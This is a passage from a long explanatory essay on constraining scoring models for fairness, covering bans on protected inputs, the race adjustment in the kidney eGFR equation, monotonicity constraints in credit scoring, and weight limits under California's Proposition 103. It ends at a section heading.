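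A tester could still catch that model by comparing a man and a woman who both took no leave. The rule in Cooper and Bousdira's example about working from home is harder to catch. A company allows employees who recently took parental leave to work from home, except part-timers who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule never mentions sex. But company policy requires women who give birth to take leave both before and after, and part-time men cannot take both. A father who works part time and took leave may therefore work from home, while a part-time employee who is a mother and gave birth may not. The rule still passes a test for whether the decision depends on sex, because no man and woman with identical permitted inputs get different decisions.

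Their solution is to examine the reasons for each decision. They look for a minimal set of facts that settles the decision on its own, and discard it if another set also settles the decision and covers more people. For the part-time mother, "part-time, with leave before and after the birth" is enough to guarantee a refusal. "Part-time woman" also guarantees one and covers more people, so it is the better explanation. Since it includes sex, the decision is unfair. This method catches unfair decisions that the simpler test misses. But a standard logic solver can carry out the simpler test in a single run, while the search for explanations can be much harder. Cooper and Bousdira concede that this makes their definitions difficult to apply in practice.

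A ban on an input can fail even when nobody uses that input. For example, an adoption agency must not consider whether two would-be parents are of the same race, but it may consider whether the child is of the same race as each parent, which Cooper and Bousdira assume is legitimate for the example. If the agency approves only couples in which both parents match the child, it rejects every mixed-race couple without using the banned input. If it requires only one parent to match, mixed-race couples can adopt, and the banned input plays no part in any explanation of its decisions.

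The ban could be extended to every input that the protected attribute affects. That works for maternity leave. But someone on maternity leave must also have a job, and banning employment status for that reason would go too far. Cooper and Bousdira suggest drawing a diagram of causes and banning every input downstream of the protected attribute. This seems workable for sex and parental leave, but for race in the United States it runs into Yang and Dobbie's difficulty again, because so many inputs are downstream of race.

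### Race in the kidney equation

For years, American doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included race. The formula uses the level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A low eGFR means poor function. The older equations raised the result for Black patients by about 16 to 18 percent, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. The adjustment came from studies published in the 1990s that found higher creatinine among Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive describes as a misconception and a stereotype.

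The increase mattered because patients in the US can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant only once their eGFR falls below 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Suppose two patients have the same creatinine, age and sex, and the equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's result to about 21, so that patient's wait does not start. The adjustment kept every Black patient with an unadjusted result between about 17 and 20 from qualifying until their kidneys got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reported that the calculation delayed access to transplants for years.

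In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. A race-free equation based on creatinine, age and sex followed in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required race-neutral calculations for new registrations. This didn't correct the records of Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started late. A further policy in January 2023 gave every kidney program until January 3, 2024 to find these patients and backdate their waiting time.

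A national study found that the correction credited more than 21,000 candidates with extra waiting time, 1.7 years on average, as Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy in data on 181,314 candidates, according to HealthDay (2026). They linked the change to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but one would expect moving people up a queue to increase their transplants.

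Many eligible patients did not receive a correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one hospital who qualified for one, and 109 received it. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results that the policy required, and nine had died. The rest had already received a transplant or were no longer on the list. CU Anschutz reports that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a correction.

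The best argument against the change is that it could make estimates less accurate. Suppose creatinine really does run higher on average in Black patients than in others with the same kidney function. A single formula fitted to everyone would then fall between the two groups, giving estimates that are too low for Black patients and too high for others. The insurer's score was wrong in opposite directions after the ban for the same reason. An estimate that is too high delays treatment, and one that is too low may lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the kidneys could clear. The two sides dispute whether the 1990s finding reflects such a difference in creatinine, and what causes it.

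Supporters of the change have two replies. The first is that an average difference between groups is a poor guide to an individual patient's muscle mass. The second is a legal and moral principle that Starr (2023) discusses in *Statistical Discrimination*: the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected statistical generalizations about groups as an excuse for otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals. Starr argues that racial formulas in medicine violate this principle by making care harder to get for Black patients than for others with identical symptoms. Applied strictly, though, the principle would also count against using sex, which the new equation keeps. Defenders of the 2021 equation therefore need another reason to treat race differently, perhaps that race is a much cruder guide to a person's body than sex is.

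By late 2026 the race-free calculation was settled policy, but its consequences were still in dispute. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) updated the waiting-time rules from September 10, 2025, and programs must check newly registered candidates as well as those on the list in 2023. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's discrimination suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing proceed (Law360, *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*). That month another judge was considering whether a similar suit could proceed as a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

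The gains in transplants have leveled off. Pranav Garimella, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy made up for a historical wrong and that getting onto the waiting list remains the obstacle. Garimella also said the extra transplants for Black candidates did not reduce transplants for others. That can be true of total transplants if the supply of kidneys grows, but waiting time decides who goes first, so some patients must have moved back in the queue.

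### When the forbidden input is in the text

In the kidney equation, race was a single term that a committee could remove. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, can score a job applicant's résumé or a borrower's letter directly, so the modeler has no such term to remove. Even if the modeler deletes the box marked "sex", the text may still mention a first name, a women's college or a maternity leave.

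One option is to remove clues to the applicant's sex before the model reads the letter. The ban is then only as effective as the removal, and removing every clue may mean removing most of the applicant's career. Another option is to have the language model fill in a short form, for example with income and months behind on payments, and to let a small conventional model compute the score from that form. The small model never receives the applicant's sex, but the language model still sees the clues and might interpret an ambiguous sentence about a missed payment more generously for some applicants than for others.

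The simplest option is to tell the model to ignore race and sex. This instruction is written after training, so it is neither a hard constraint, which would rule out models during training, nor a penalty, which would discourage breaking the rule. The model processes it as more text, and only testing can show how it affects the scores. A lender could take 1,000 real letters, copy each with only the name and pronouns changed, and score both versions with and without the instruction. The lender should repeat each run, since a language model can give the same letter different scores. If the gap between versions disappears, that is evidence about those letters, that wording of the instruction and that version of the model, but the model could still break the rule on the next letter.

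A model that gives both copies of every letter the same score can still put too much weight on a proxy such as a neighborhood or a school, as the insurer's model did with parking. An instruction to ignore Z also does not specify whether the modeler wants 0.6 + 3.8X or 1.5 + 2X, since neither formula contains Z.

A version of averaging out for text gives a firmer guarantee. The lender can replace the name in every letter with each name on the same fixed list, then use the average of the resulting scores. The applicant's own name then cannot affect the result, even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The guarantee covers only what the lender varies, so a mention of maternity leave would still count unless the lender varied that too.

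### A duty about process

People can defend a ban without claiming that it improves anyone's results. On this view, decision-makers owe it to applicants not to hold their race or sex against them, even if a model that used race would be more accurate or leave everyone slightly better off. This duty is a side constraint in Nozick's sense. It is also unusually easy to honor, because a model built without access to Z will still lack that access in later years.

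The worked example raises a difficulty for this defense because the duty can be read in two ways. If the duty is to ignore a person's group, the insurer can charge $440 for street parking and still fulfill it. If the duty is to avoid charging people for their group, the same price seems to breach it, since $180 of the $380 difference between street and garage parking exists only because members tend to park on the street. Yang and Dobbie take the second view, arguing that averaging out respects equal protection better than commonly used algorithms that leave race out, although the modeler has to use race in training. The second reading seems closer to what applicants care about. But it requires them to trust that a company holding their race on file will use it only to cancel its influence, and anyone who doubts that has good reason to prefer the cruder rule.

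The objection that a ban can hurt the people it protects is strongest when a high score brings help. Let 2X + 3Z now measure medical need. A group member with X = 0 has a need of 3, and a non-member with X = 1 has a need of 2. After a ban on Z, their scores are 0.6 and 4.4, so the person with the greater need ranks lower. Averaging out Z gives 1.5 and 3.5, which is the same wrong order. A strict defender of the duty has to accept this, just as Nozick's official has to let the mob riot. But removing race helped Black kidney patients, because the formula that used it had put them further back in line. Whether a ban helps or harms a group therefore depends on whether the weight on Z was right and whether people want a high or a low score.

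Correcting some harms also requires a decision-maker to look at Z. OPTN could not have corrected waiting times without asking which candidates were Black. Anyone who opposes every use of race would have to oppose this correction as well as the old equation. Other defenders of a ban can distinguish the two uses. In the equation, a patient's race served as evidence about their muscle mass, which is a generalization about a group. In the correction, it served as evidence of which formula the clinic had applied to them, and the policy then required laboratory records showing that the individual patient would have qualified sooner.

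## Fixing the direction in which an input may count

A ban is too blunt for most inputs. The imaginary lender wants its model to use how many months a borrower is behind on existing payments, which predicts default well, as long as nobody improves their score by falling further behind. A monotonicity constraint keeps the input in the model and fixes the direction in which it may move the score.

### All else held fixed

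Let z be the input of ethical interest, x all the other inputs together, and f(x, z) the score. The score never falls as z rises if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z)

for every x, every z and every δ greater than zero. Turning the inequality around gives the version the lender needs for months behind, where a higher count must never raise the score. For a smooth function, the condition means that the slope in z is never negative. For an input made of categories, Wang and Gupta suggest turning each category into a yes-or-no input and constraining that.

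The same x appears on both sides of the inequality, so the constraint compares an applicant with a hypothetical applicant who differs in only one input. It does not cover two people who differ in two inputs. If Ann is up to date and earns $20,000, and Bob is one month behind and earns $90,000, the model may score Bob higher than Ann, but not higher than it would score him if he were up to date.

The inequality also allows equality, so a model that ignores z satisfies it. This matters more for some purposes than for others.

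### Two norms

Wang and Gupta use the constraint to express two moral norms. The first is not to penalize people for good attributes. They illustrate it with a model that scores résumés by years of experience. The best-fitting curve falls for the most experienced candidates because the past scores it was trained on reflected age discrimination, and it dips among candidates with little experience because it fit noise. Requiring that more experience never lower the score removes both faults. They would also apply the norm to an app that suggests a babysitter's pay, which should not fall as the hours increase.

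The second norm is to favor the less fortunate of two people who are otherwise alike. American transplant policy gives sicker patients higher scores, and a charity might want never to rank a school lower for being poorer.

A lender and a charity can use the same mathematical constraint for different reasons. A lender that refuses to penalize prompt payment usually believes that prompt payers are safer, so if the data disagree, it suspects noise or bias. A charity that favors poor schools may keep to its norm even if projects at poor schools reliably do worse. The constraint then prevents the model from using a real pattern, so the charity should expect to lose accuracy.

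### Projecting a curve

Wang and Gupta's experiments use an additive model, in which the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. If one input rises from z to z + δ and the others stay fixed, only that input's curve, c, contributes a different amount, so the score changes by c(z + δ) − c(z). To ensure that raising the input never lowers the score, the modeler only has to keep that curve from falling. Each curve consists of straight segments between 20 points, and training adjusts the heights of those points.

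Each training step adjusts the heights slightly to reduce the loss, which may put them out of order. Before the next step, the program replaces them with the closest set of heights that is in order, a process called projection.

Suppose four bins of months behind hold equal numbers of borrowers, with default rates of 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.50. Predicted default must never fall from one bin to the next, and the second and third bins break the rule. The projection replaces both with their average:

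| Months behind | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the data | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After projection | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.50 |

Averaging moves each of the two rates by 0.025, for a total squared change of 0.00125. Lowering 0.35 to 0.30 and leaving the other rate alone would double that to 0.0025. If the first rate had been 0.33, the new 0.325 would fall below it, and all three bins would have to be averaged to 0.327. Larger bins get more weight in the average, which is why the lender's rows of 40 and 10 borrowers share 0.52. Statisticians call this method isotonic regression, and it dates from the 1950s.

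If the rates run entirely the wrong way (0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20), the closest permitted height is 0.3375 in every bin. The constraint then stops the model from using the input, without reversing its effect.

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes the same result in a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. The model had learned to treat some signs of worse disease as protective. Seven constraints removed every violation the researchers had detected, and three of the inputs stopped affecting the prediction. The model ranked patients no worse than before. Its AUC was 0.723, against 0.713 for a standard logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient whose cancer returned above a random patient whose cancer did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

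Ignoring the input is a good outcome under the first norm, since nobody loses points for a good attribute. It is not enough under the second, which is meant to favor the disadvantaged. If the data would lead a model to score poor schools lower, a charity that imposes the constraint gets a model that ignores poverty and so favors nobody. To favor poor schools, the charity must require a minimum gap in scores and choose its size.

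### Trees and neural networks

Many lenders use boosted trees instead of additive models. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, and gives each final group, or leaf, a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. If no tree's output falls as the number of months behind rises, the sum doesn't fall either, so the program can enforce the constraint one tree at a time. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, explains that two popular libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, do this by restricting the splits a tree may make and bounding its leaf values.

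The restriction on splits is not enough by itself. Suppose a tree first splits borrowers by whether they are at least two months behind, and predicts a default risk of 0.20 for those who are not and 0.40 for those who are. That split is in the right order. The tree then divides the first group by income, giving low earners 0.34, and the second by credit history, giving people with long histories 0.28. Neither of these splits uses months behind, but the predicted risk for a low earner with a long history drops from 0.34 to 0.28 when they fall two months behind.

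A common remedy takes the midpoint of the first split, 0.30, and makes it a ceiling for estimates on the "no" side and a floor for estimates on the "yes" side, so both numbers become 0.30. The drawback of this guarantee is that the ceiling also holds down the estimate for low earners with short histories, even though 0.34 might not have caused a reversal for them.

In a neural network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sums through a fixed curve. If the weights are never negative and the curve never falls, raising an input cannot lower anything in later layers, including the final score. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, uses this argument to prove that a network's risk score never falls when a borrower's exposure rises. The program computes each weight as ln(1 + e^θ), which is always positive,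 so training can set θ to any value. An input that ought to lower the score enters as a constant minus its value. To leave some inputs unconstrained, the modeler can allow negative weights on those inputs, but only in the first layer.

If the curve only bends upward, a network with non-negative weights can only produce shapes that bend upward, so the effect of an input can never level off. Tan uses an S-shaped curve to avoid this.

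Other modelers penalize slopes in the wrong direction during training. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, increase the penalty and retrain until no violations remain. Their network is additive, so they can check each input's curve separately at evenly spaced points, which takes little computation and is thorough if the points are close together. Gupta, Marla and colleagues (2021), in *PenDer*, also penalize such slopes, and report better test performance than the kind of model Wang and Gupta's software builds. Checking is much harder for networks that mix their inputs. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, warns that a penalty reduces violations but does not guarantee that there are none, and that the remaining ones depend on the particular inputs and are difficult to audit.

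### The 2020 experiments

Wang and Gupta tested the additive model on three public datasets, using 70 percent of the records for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing. The tasks were to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam, whether Taiwanese credit-card users would default, and whether the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.org would class a teacher's request as "exciting". That label depended partly on whether donors fully funded the request.

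| Task | Records | Inputs | Constraints | Test result without | Test result with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 27,234 | 2 | 2 | 94.89% correct | 94.97% correct |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 2 | 1 | 81.55% correct | 81.60% correct |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 24 | 6 | 82.02% correct | 80.86% correct |
| School funding | 619,327 | 2 | 2 | AUC 0.517 | AUC 0.518 |
| School funding | 619,327 | 28 | 2 | AUC 0.746 | AUC 0.746 |

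The law school data show how easily a flexible model can violate the first norm. The two inputs were undergraduate grade average and score on the law school entrance test (LSAT). A small neural network trained on 19,064 examples gave students with an LSAT score of 15 a more favorable prediction if their grade average was 2.7 than if it was 3.5. Boosted trees made similar errors. Few students had LSAT scores that low, so the models had little data to learn from in that range.

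The accuracies in that experiment are weak evidence that the constraint does not reduce accuracy. Nearly everyone passes the bar exam, and models that hardly improve on predicting a pass for everyone will score about the same, constrained or not. A tutorial from TensorFlow, the Google software library, reruns the experiment and also finds no loss, with 94.87 percent correct with the constraints and 94.80 percent without. But according to its log, 2,203 of the 2,328 students set aside for tuning had passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.6 percent of the time. The tutorial's boosted trees identified four of the 125 who failed.

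The two-input funding model predicts barely better than chance, so it doesn't prove much either. The 28-input version is better evidence, because its AUC of 0.746 is high enough for a loss of accuracy to show, and there was none. It also gave higher scores to poorer schools and to projects that reached more students, other things equal, and it reduced the gaps between poverty levels that Wang and Gupta measured.

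### Was the credit result chance?

The exception is the credit model with 24 inputs, which lost 1.16 points of accuracy when six monthly repayment records each got a constraint. Wang and Gupta attribute the loss to chance because accuracy on the training data fell only from 82.44 to 82.35 percent.

If the two models had been tested on separate samples of 6,000 people, chance could plausibly explain the 70 or so extra mistakes. The standard error would be about half a percentage point for each accuracy and 0.7 points for the difference, so a gap of 1.16 points or more would occur by chance about one time in ten.

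But both models were tested on the same 6,000 people, so a hard batch of cases would have hurt the accuracy of both. The comparison depends only on the people whom one model got right and the other got wrong. Call their number D. If the models were equally good, each of these people would be equally likely to be either model's mistake, and the difference in mistakes would typically be around the square root of D. If D were 300, that would be about 17, and a gap of 70 would be four times the typical size. A gap of 70 falls within the ordinary range of chance, about twice the square root, only if D is at least 1,275, more than a fifth of the test set. D can't be calculated from the published accuracies, but two additive models that differ in the shape of six curves, and perform almost identically in training, would seldom disagree on that many people.

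So an unlucky draw of test cases is a poor explanation. The training figures are still puzzling, though, because a constraint that really lowered accuracy by a point should have lowered training accuracy by a similar amount. A bad training run or a badly tuned setting could produce this pattern. Repeating the experiment over many random splits would distinguish between these explanations.

Koklev later ran something close to that check. He trained models with three boosted-tree libraries on 21,000 of the same Taiwanese records and tested them on another 9,000. He constrained nine of the 23 inputs, tuned the constrained and unconstrained models in the same way, and resampled the test cases 1,000 times to estimate uncertainty. The constraints lowered AUC by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 percent of its value, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. This shows a small but real loss in performance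 from constraints on this dataset, but it does not confirm a loss of 1.16 points because the models and the measure are different.

### The cost in credit scoring

Koklev's benchmark covers five public credit datasets. He also trained models with every constraint deliberately reversed, so that, for example, a higher income had to raise predicted default. With XGBoost, the percentage of AUC lost was:

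| Dataset | Training records | Inputs constrained | Loss, sensible direction | Loss, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 21.2 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3 | about 4 |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

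The German test set had only 300 people, so neither German figure is distinguishable from zero. On the two largest datasets, sensible constraints barely reduced performance. The loss was larger on the Polish data, where the average squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by about 13 percent, which matters to any lender that compares a probability with a threshold. Koklev blames the number of constraints, which was large for the size of the data. Alternatively, some of the 41 directions may be wrong, since the sensible constraints reduced performance more than half as much as the reversed ones did. Koklev suggests rechecking the directions after such a result.

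He imposed constraints only where economic reasoning and the training data supported them. The cost of favoring the less fortunate may therefore be nearer to the last column. A lender that required its score never to fall as income falls would be imposing one of Koklev's reversed constraints on purpose. (He reversed all of them at once, so a single one should cost less.)

Tan measured a different drawback using records of 458,913 American Express customers. When Tan raised the inputs of an unconstrained model with 188 inputs, its risk score moved against the overall direction in the development data 9 to 15 percent of the time. This never happened in models with constraints. The strictest rule for individual inputs kept only the 87 that had a clear direction and constrained all of them. That lowered performance from 0.783 to about 0.769 on a measure with a maximum of 1, a drop that includes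 the loss from removing the other 101 inputs. Tan calls a guarantee for every input a normative commitment and says that regulators do not mandate it.

An input's effect can appear reversed in the data for reasons other than noise. Chen and Ye suggest two in lending. When a debt is long overdue, the company may sell it to a collection agency, whose aggressive tactics get it paid. And people with a default on record struggle to get credit, so the ones who appear in the data are unusual. In the first case the reversal is real, because very late payers in that dataset did repay more often, and a model that gives them better scores is more accurate on it. The constraint then amounts to a decision that repayment under pressure from a collector should not earn anyone a better score, and the constrained model will be less accurate when tested on the same kind of data.

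### Contesting a refusal

An applicant might use a violation to challenge a decision. Under the lender's original table, someone refused a loan while two months behind, with a score of 0.50, could point out that missing another payment would have raised their score to 0.60 and got them the loan.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that this is not enough to overturn the refusal. If repayment never becomes more likely as people fall further behind, then 0.50 and 0.60 cannot both be right, but either could be wrong. They prove a general version for LIME, a tool that explains a score by fitting a straight-line model to the scores of imaginary people close to the applicant. If the line slopes the wrong way and fits those scores closely enough, the scoring model is inaccurate somewhere near the applicant, though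 perhaps not for the applicant.

The lender's repair supports them. After the lender retrained the model to satisfy the constraint, both groups scored 0.52 and the lender refused both, including the applicant, who had been right about the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues look only at whether a decision follows from the decision-maker's own principles and the facts. The applicant can also complain that the lender treated a worse payer better, which is true whichever score was wrong. But the lender can answer this by refusing the other person too, so it is a complaint about the rule more than a claim to a loan. To support a claim to a loan, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other evidence: an error in the recorded facts, relevant facts that the model never considered, or a set of equally good models that disagree about the applicant.

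Constraints help more directly with explanations. US lenders must give reasons when they decline an application. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, argue that a model without sensible directions cannot provide reasonable explanations, since the reason given could in principle be that an applicant had too few late payments. They constrained six of ten inputs in a neural network, using data on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. AUC on 5,000 test cases was 0.797, against 0.787 for an unconstrained network, so the constraints did not visibly reduce performance.

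### Old age in American credit scoring

One US lending rule comes close to a monotonicity constraint. Section 1002.6 of Regulation B, as the CFPB publishes it, lets a statistically sound scoring system use age but not give old age "a negative factor or value". In a points system, as already described, this means that applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points as the most favored younger group. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same wording on age, so the 2026 changes, which removed the effects test from this section, left the age rule in place.

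Suppose a lender sorts applicants into four age groups of equal size, and the points that best fit its data are 12 for ages 18 to 29, 25 for 30 to 44, 20 for 45 to 61, and 15 for 62 and over. The rule forbids this because the oldest group gets fewer points than the group aged 30 to 44. It would allow 12, 25, 20 and 25, even though points fall between the second and third groups, which a monotonicity constraint would forbid. Any scorecard that meets a monotonicity constraint, with points never falling as age rises, also satisfies the rule.

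Training would not produce 12, 25, 20 and 25 either. The closest permitted set of points is 12, 20, 20 and 20, so the oldest group gains five points and the group aged 30 to 44 loses five. The rule protects the elderly relative to everyone else, and the lender can meet it by raising their points or by lowering other people's.

The commentary addresses one way around the rule, in which a lender builds separate scorecards for different ages and claims that none of them scores age. The CFPB accepts this claim if the card that includes the elderly covers a wide range of ages. If that card covers a narrower range, the system does score age, and the lender must make sure that age does not count against the elderly. The rule is stricter when a loan officer decides by judgment. The officer may not base the decision on age itself, and may only consider how age bears on something else, such as whether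 an applicant's income will last until the loan matures. Any lender may use age to favor an elderly applicant.

The rule covers points assigned for age itself, not for other inputs that change with age. An applicant whose income halves at retirement may score lower at 70 than at 60 without any breach. A separate provision bars lenders from discounting income because it comes from a pension, but they may still count the amount.

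### Inputs that change together

Retirement is an example of a general problem, since people rarely change in one respect only. Suppose the lender's model is

score = 0.80 − 0.05M + 0.08C,

where M is months behind and C is the number of times the borrower has spoken with the lender's collections staff. The model satisfies the constraint on M, and an auditor who changes M alone will see the score fall by 0.05 every time. But the staff call each borrower once for every month missed. Someone who falls another month behind therefore raises both inputs by one, and the score goes up by 0.03.

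The lender could also forbid C from raising the score. Wang and Gupta say that modelers must identify and constrain all the relevant inputs for the method to be completely effective. But borrowers who talk to the staff may be better risks for a legitimate reason. A more precise remedy is to require that the score not rise when M and C increase together, which means their weights must add up to zero or less. Choosing this constraint requires knowing how the inputs move together in practice, which the model's formula does not show.

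Chen and Ye address a problem that constraining each input separately does not prevent. Some companies keep one count of payments up to six months late and another of payments more than six months late. If each payment in the first count lowers the score by 0.10 and each in the second lowers it by 0.04, both inputs count in the right direction. Yet when a debt passes the six-month mark, it moves from the first count to the second, and the score rises by 0.06. Chen and Ye add a constraint on the pair: starting from equal counts, one more very late payment must lower the score at least as much as one more slightly late payment. They require equal counts because other comparisons are unclear. With credit inquiries, for instance, they find it unclear whether five recent ones are worse than two recent and three old.

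Testing has a related difficulty. Nair and colleagues point out that changing one of several strongly correlated inputs can describe a person unlike anyone in the data, and the fitted model is unreliable for such people. They advise treating correlated inputs as a group when explaining a decision. This unreliability matters less for a constraint, because the guarantee also holds for unlikely people. But a guarantee that compares an applicant with someone who could not exist may be of little use to real applicants.

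### Inputs with no order

The definition requires an input z whose value can increase. Wang and Gupta say that their method does not apply directly to addresses, photographs or voice recordings, because one photograph, for example, cannot be greater than another.

When an input has no natural order, the usual solution is to compute something from it that does. A school's address has no order, but its district's poverty rate does, so a charity can constrain how its model uses that rate. An insurer that receives photographs of damaged roofs could have one model estimate the damaged area in square meters and a second set the payment, with a constraint that the payment never fall as the estimated area grows. The guarantee then applies only to the estimate. If the first model estimates 12 square meters for a badly damaged roof and 15 for a less damaged one, the owner of the worse roof may get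 less even though the second model satisfies its constraint. Someone also has to choose which quantity to compute, and a different choice, such as repair cost, could rank the same two roofs in the opposite order.

### Norms that reverse at the extremes

Some norms hold only up to a point. More income usually makes a borrower safer, but Freiesleben and colleagues note that very high incomes may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow, which can justify a lower score. Koklev leaves age unconstrained because its relation to default is often U-shaped. A transplant authority that ranks sicker patients higher may still not want to give the highest rank to a patient too ill to survive the operation.

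A modeler can impose the constraint on only part of the range, for example on incomes up to $300,000. But records are usually fewest at the extremes. The 122 Taiwanese records that led the unconstrained model to reward lateness are too few to distinguish a real reversal from noise, so they cannot show whether to lift the constraint there. The decision-maker needs a reason from outside the data, such as knowledge of how self-employed people are paid or of who survives surgery, and has to give it before seeing the shape of the curve.

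## Limiting how much an input may weigh

A direction constraint controls whether an input may raise or lower the score, but not by how much. The lender's managers need a way to measure weight if they want to require that income never outweigh the payment record, and reasonable measures give different results.

### Four measures of weight

Suppose the lender's score is

score = 0.85 + 0.002 × (I − 60) − 0.10 × M,

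where I is income in thousands of dollars, M is months behind, and the average income is $60,000. The simplest measure of weight is the coefficient, the number that multiplies the input. Months behind has the larger one, 0.10 against 0.002, but this compares a month with a thousand dollars. If the modeler recorded income in hundreds of thousands of dollars, its coefficient would be 0.2, and every applicant would get the same score as before.

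Another measure is how much scores change on average when the modeler omits an input by giving everyone its average value. If incomes typically lie $25,000 from the average, omitting income changes scores by 0.05 on average. Omitting months behind changes the scores of the thousand past borrowers in the lender's table by an average of only 0.042, because 800 of them were up to date. By this measure, income outweighs the payment record.

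A modeler could instead average the gaps between neighboring categories. Each extra month behind changes the score by 0.10. If the lender sorts incomes into bands $20,000 wide, neighboring bands differ by 0.04, so the payment record weighs more. But if it uses only two bands, with average incomes of $40,000 and $93,000, the gap is about 0.11 and income again weighs more.

Feature attribution divides one person's score among the inputs. The usual method, the Shapley value from game theory, starts from the average score, reveals the person's inputs one at a time, credits each input with the change that follows, and averages the credits over every possible order. In a score that adds up its inputs, the order makes no difference, and the average size of each input's attribution equals its omission weight (0.05 and 0.042 here). Average attribution and omission weight can differ when inputs interact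 or are correlated.

*Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors* (Hunstad, 1995), written for the California Department of Insurance, compares measures like these. The difference between an input's highest and lowest effect leaves out everyone in between, while the median effect leaves out the extremes. In Hunstad's example, an insurer of a million cars sorts drivers into five mileage categories, and mileage has a weight of 63.185 when measured by omission and 0.275 when measured by category gaps. These weights are on different scales, so only weights from the same method can be compared. Hunstad also warned that insurers could manipulate the gap measure. A company could set an extreme price for a mileage category with hardly any customers, which would give mileage a high weight but almost no influence on what people pay.

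### Proposition 103

California law limits how much some factors may weigh in car insurance premiums. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to set premiums by a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, "in decreasing order of importance", and then by other factors that the state's Insurance Commissioner approves. These optional factors must be substantially related to the risk of loss. Before the vote, good drivers in Los Angeles often paid more than bad drivers elsewhere, and supporters promised that insurers would have to base premiums first on driving record "rather than on where you live". The fullest account of the rule is the California Court of Appeal's *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), a ruling on whether the state's regulations carried out the law.

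An insurer starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a number, called a relativity, for each factor. With a base rate of $800, a relativity of 1.5 for high mileage gives a premium of $1,200, and a relativity of 0.5 for low mileage gives $400.

Insurers must first estimate the relativities by sequential analysis. They take the factors in the legal order and remove from each the risk that earlier factors already explain. In the court's example, drivers with up to four years' experience start with a relativity of 1.95. These drivers already have an average relativity of 1.1 from their safety records and mileage, so the insurer divides 1.95 by 1.1 to get 1.77.

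When two factors overlap, the one analyzed first is credited with their shared effect. For the imaginary insurer in the discussion of input bans, street parking really added $200 to claims and group membership added $300. If the insurer analyzed parking first, it would attribute $380 to parking and $192 to membership. If it analyzed membership first, it would attribute $420 to membership and $128 to parking.

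Going earlier does not guarantee that a factor will matter more, though, because the second factor can still barely affect anyone's premium. So the regulations also define a weight, using the "single omit" method. For each insured car, the insurer calculates the premium with and without the factor and takes the difference, ignoring its sign. The factor's weight is the average of these differences, in dollars.

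This weight depends on who the customers are. The court imagined two companies that would charge any given driver the same price, because both use a base rate of $1,000 and mileage relativities of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. One insures two drivers with average mileage, so mileage has a weight of 0. The other insures one high-mileage and one low-mileage driver, so mileage has a weight of 200.

If the weights come out in the wrong order, the insurer must "pump" a factor, by moving its relativities further from 1, or "temper" it, by moving them closer to 1. In the court's example, four drivers have a base rate of $800. One has high mileage (relativity 1.5), two have average mileage (1.0) and one has low mileage (0.5). Mileage changes two premiums by $400 and leaves the other two unchanged, so its weight, the average change, is 200. Tempering the outer relativities to 1.2 and 0.8 cuts each $400 change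 to $160 and the weight to 80. The high-mileage driver now pays $960 instead of $1,200, and the low-mileage driver pays $640 instead of $400, although nobody's risk has changed.

### How territory outweighed driving record

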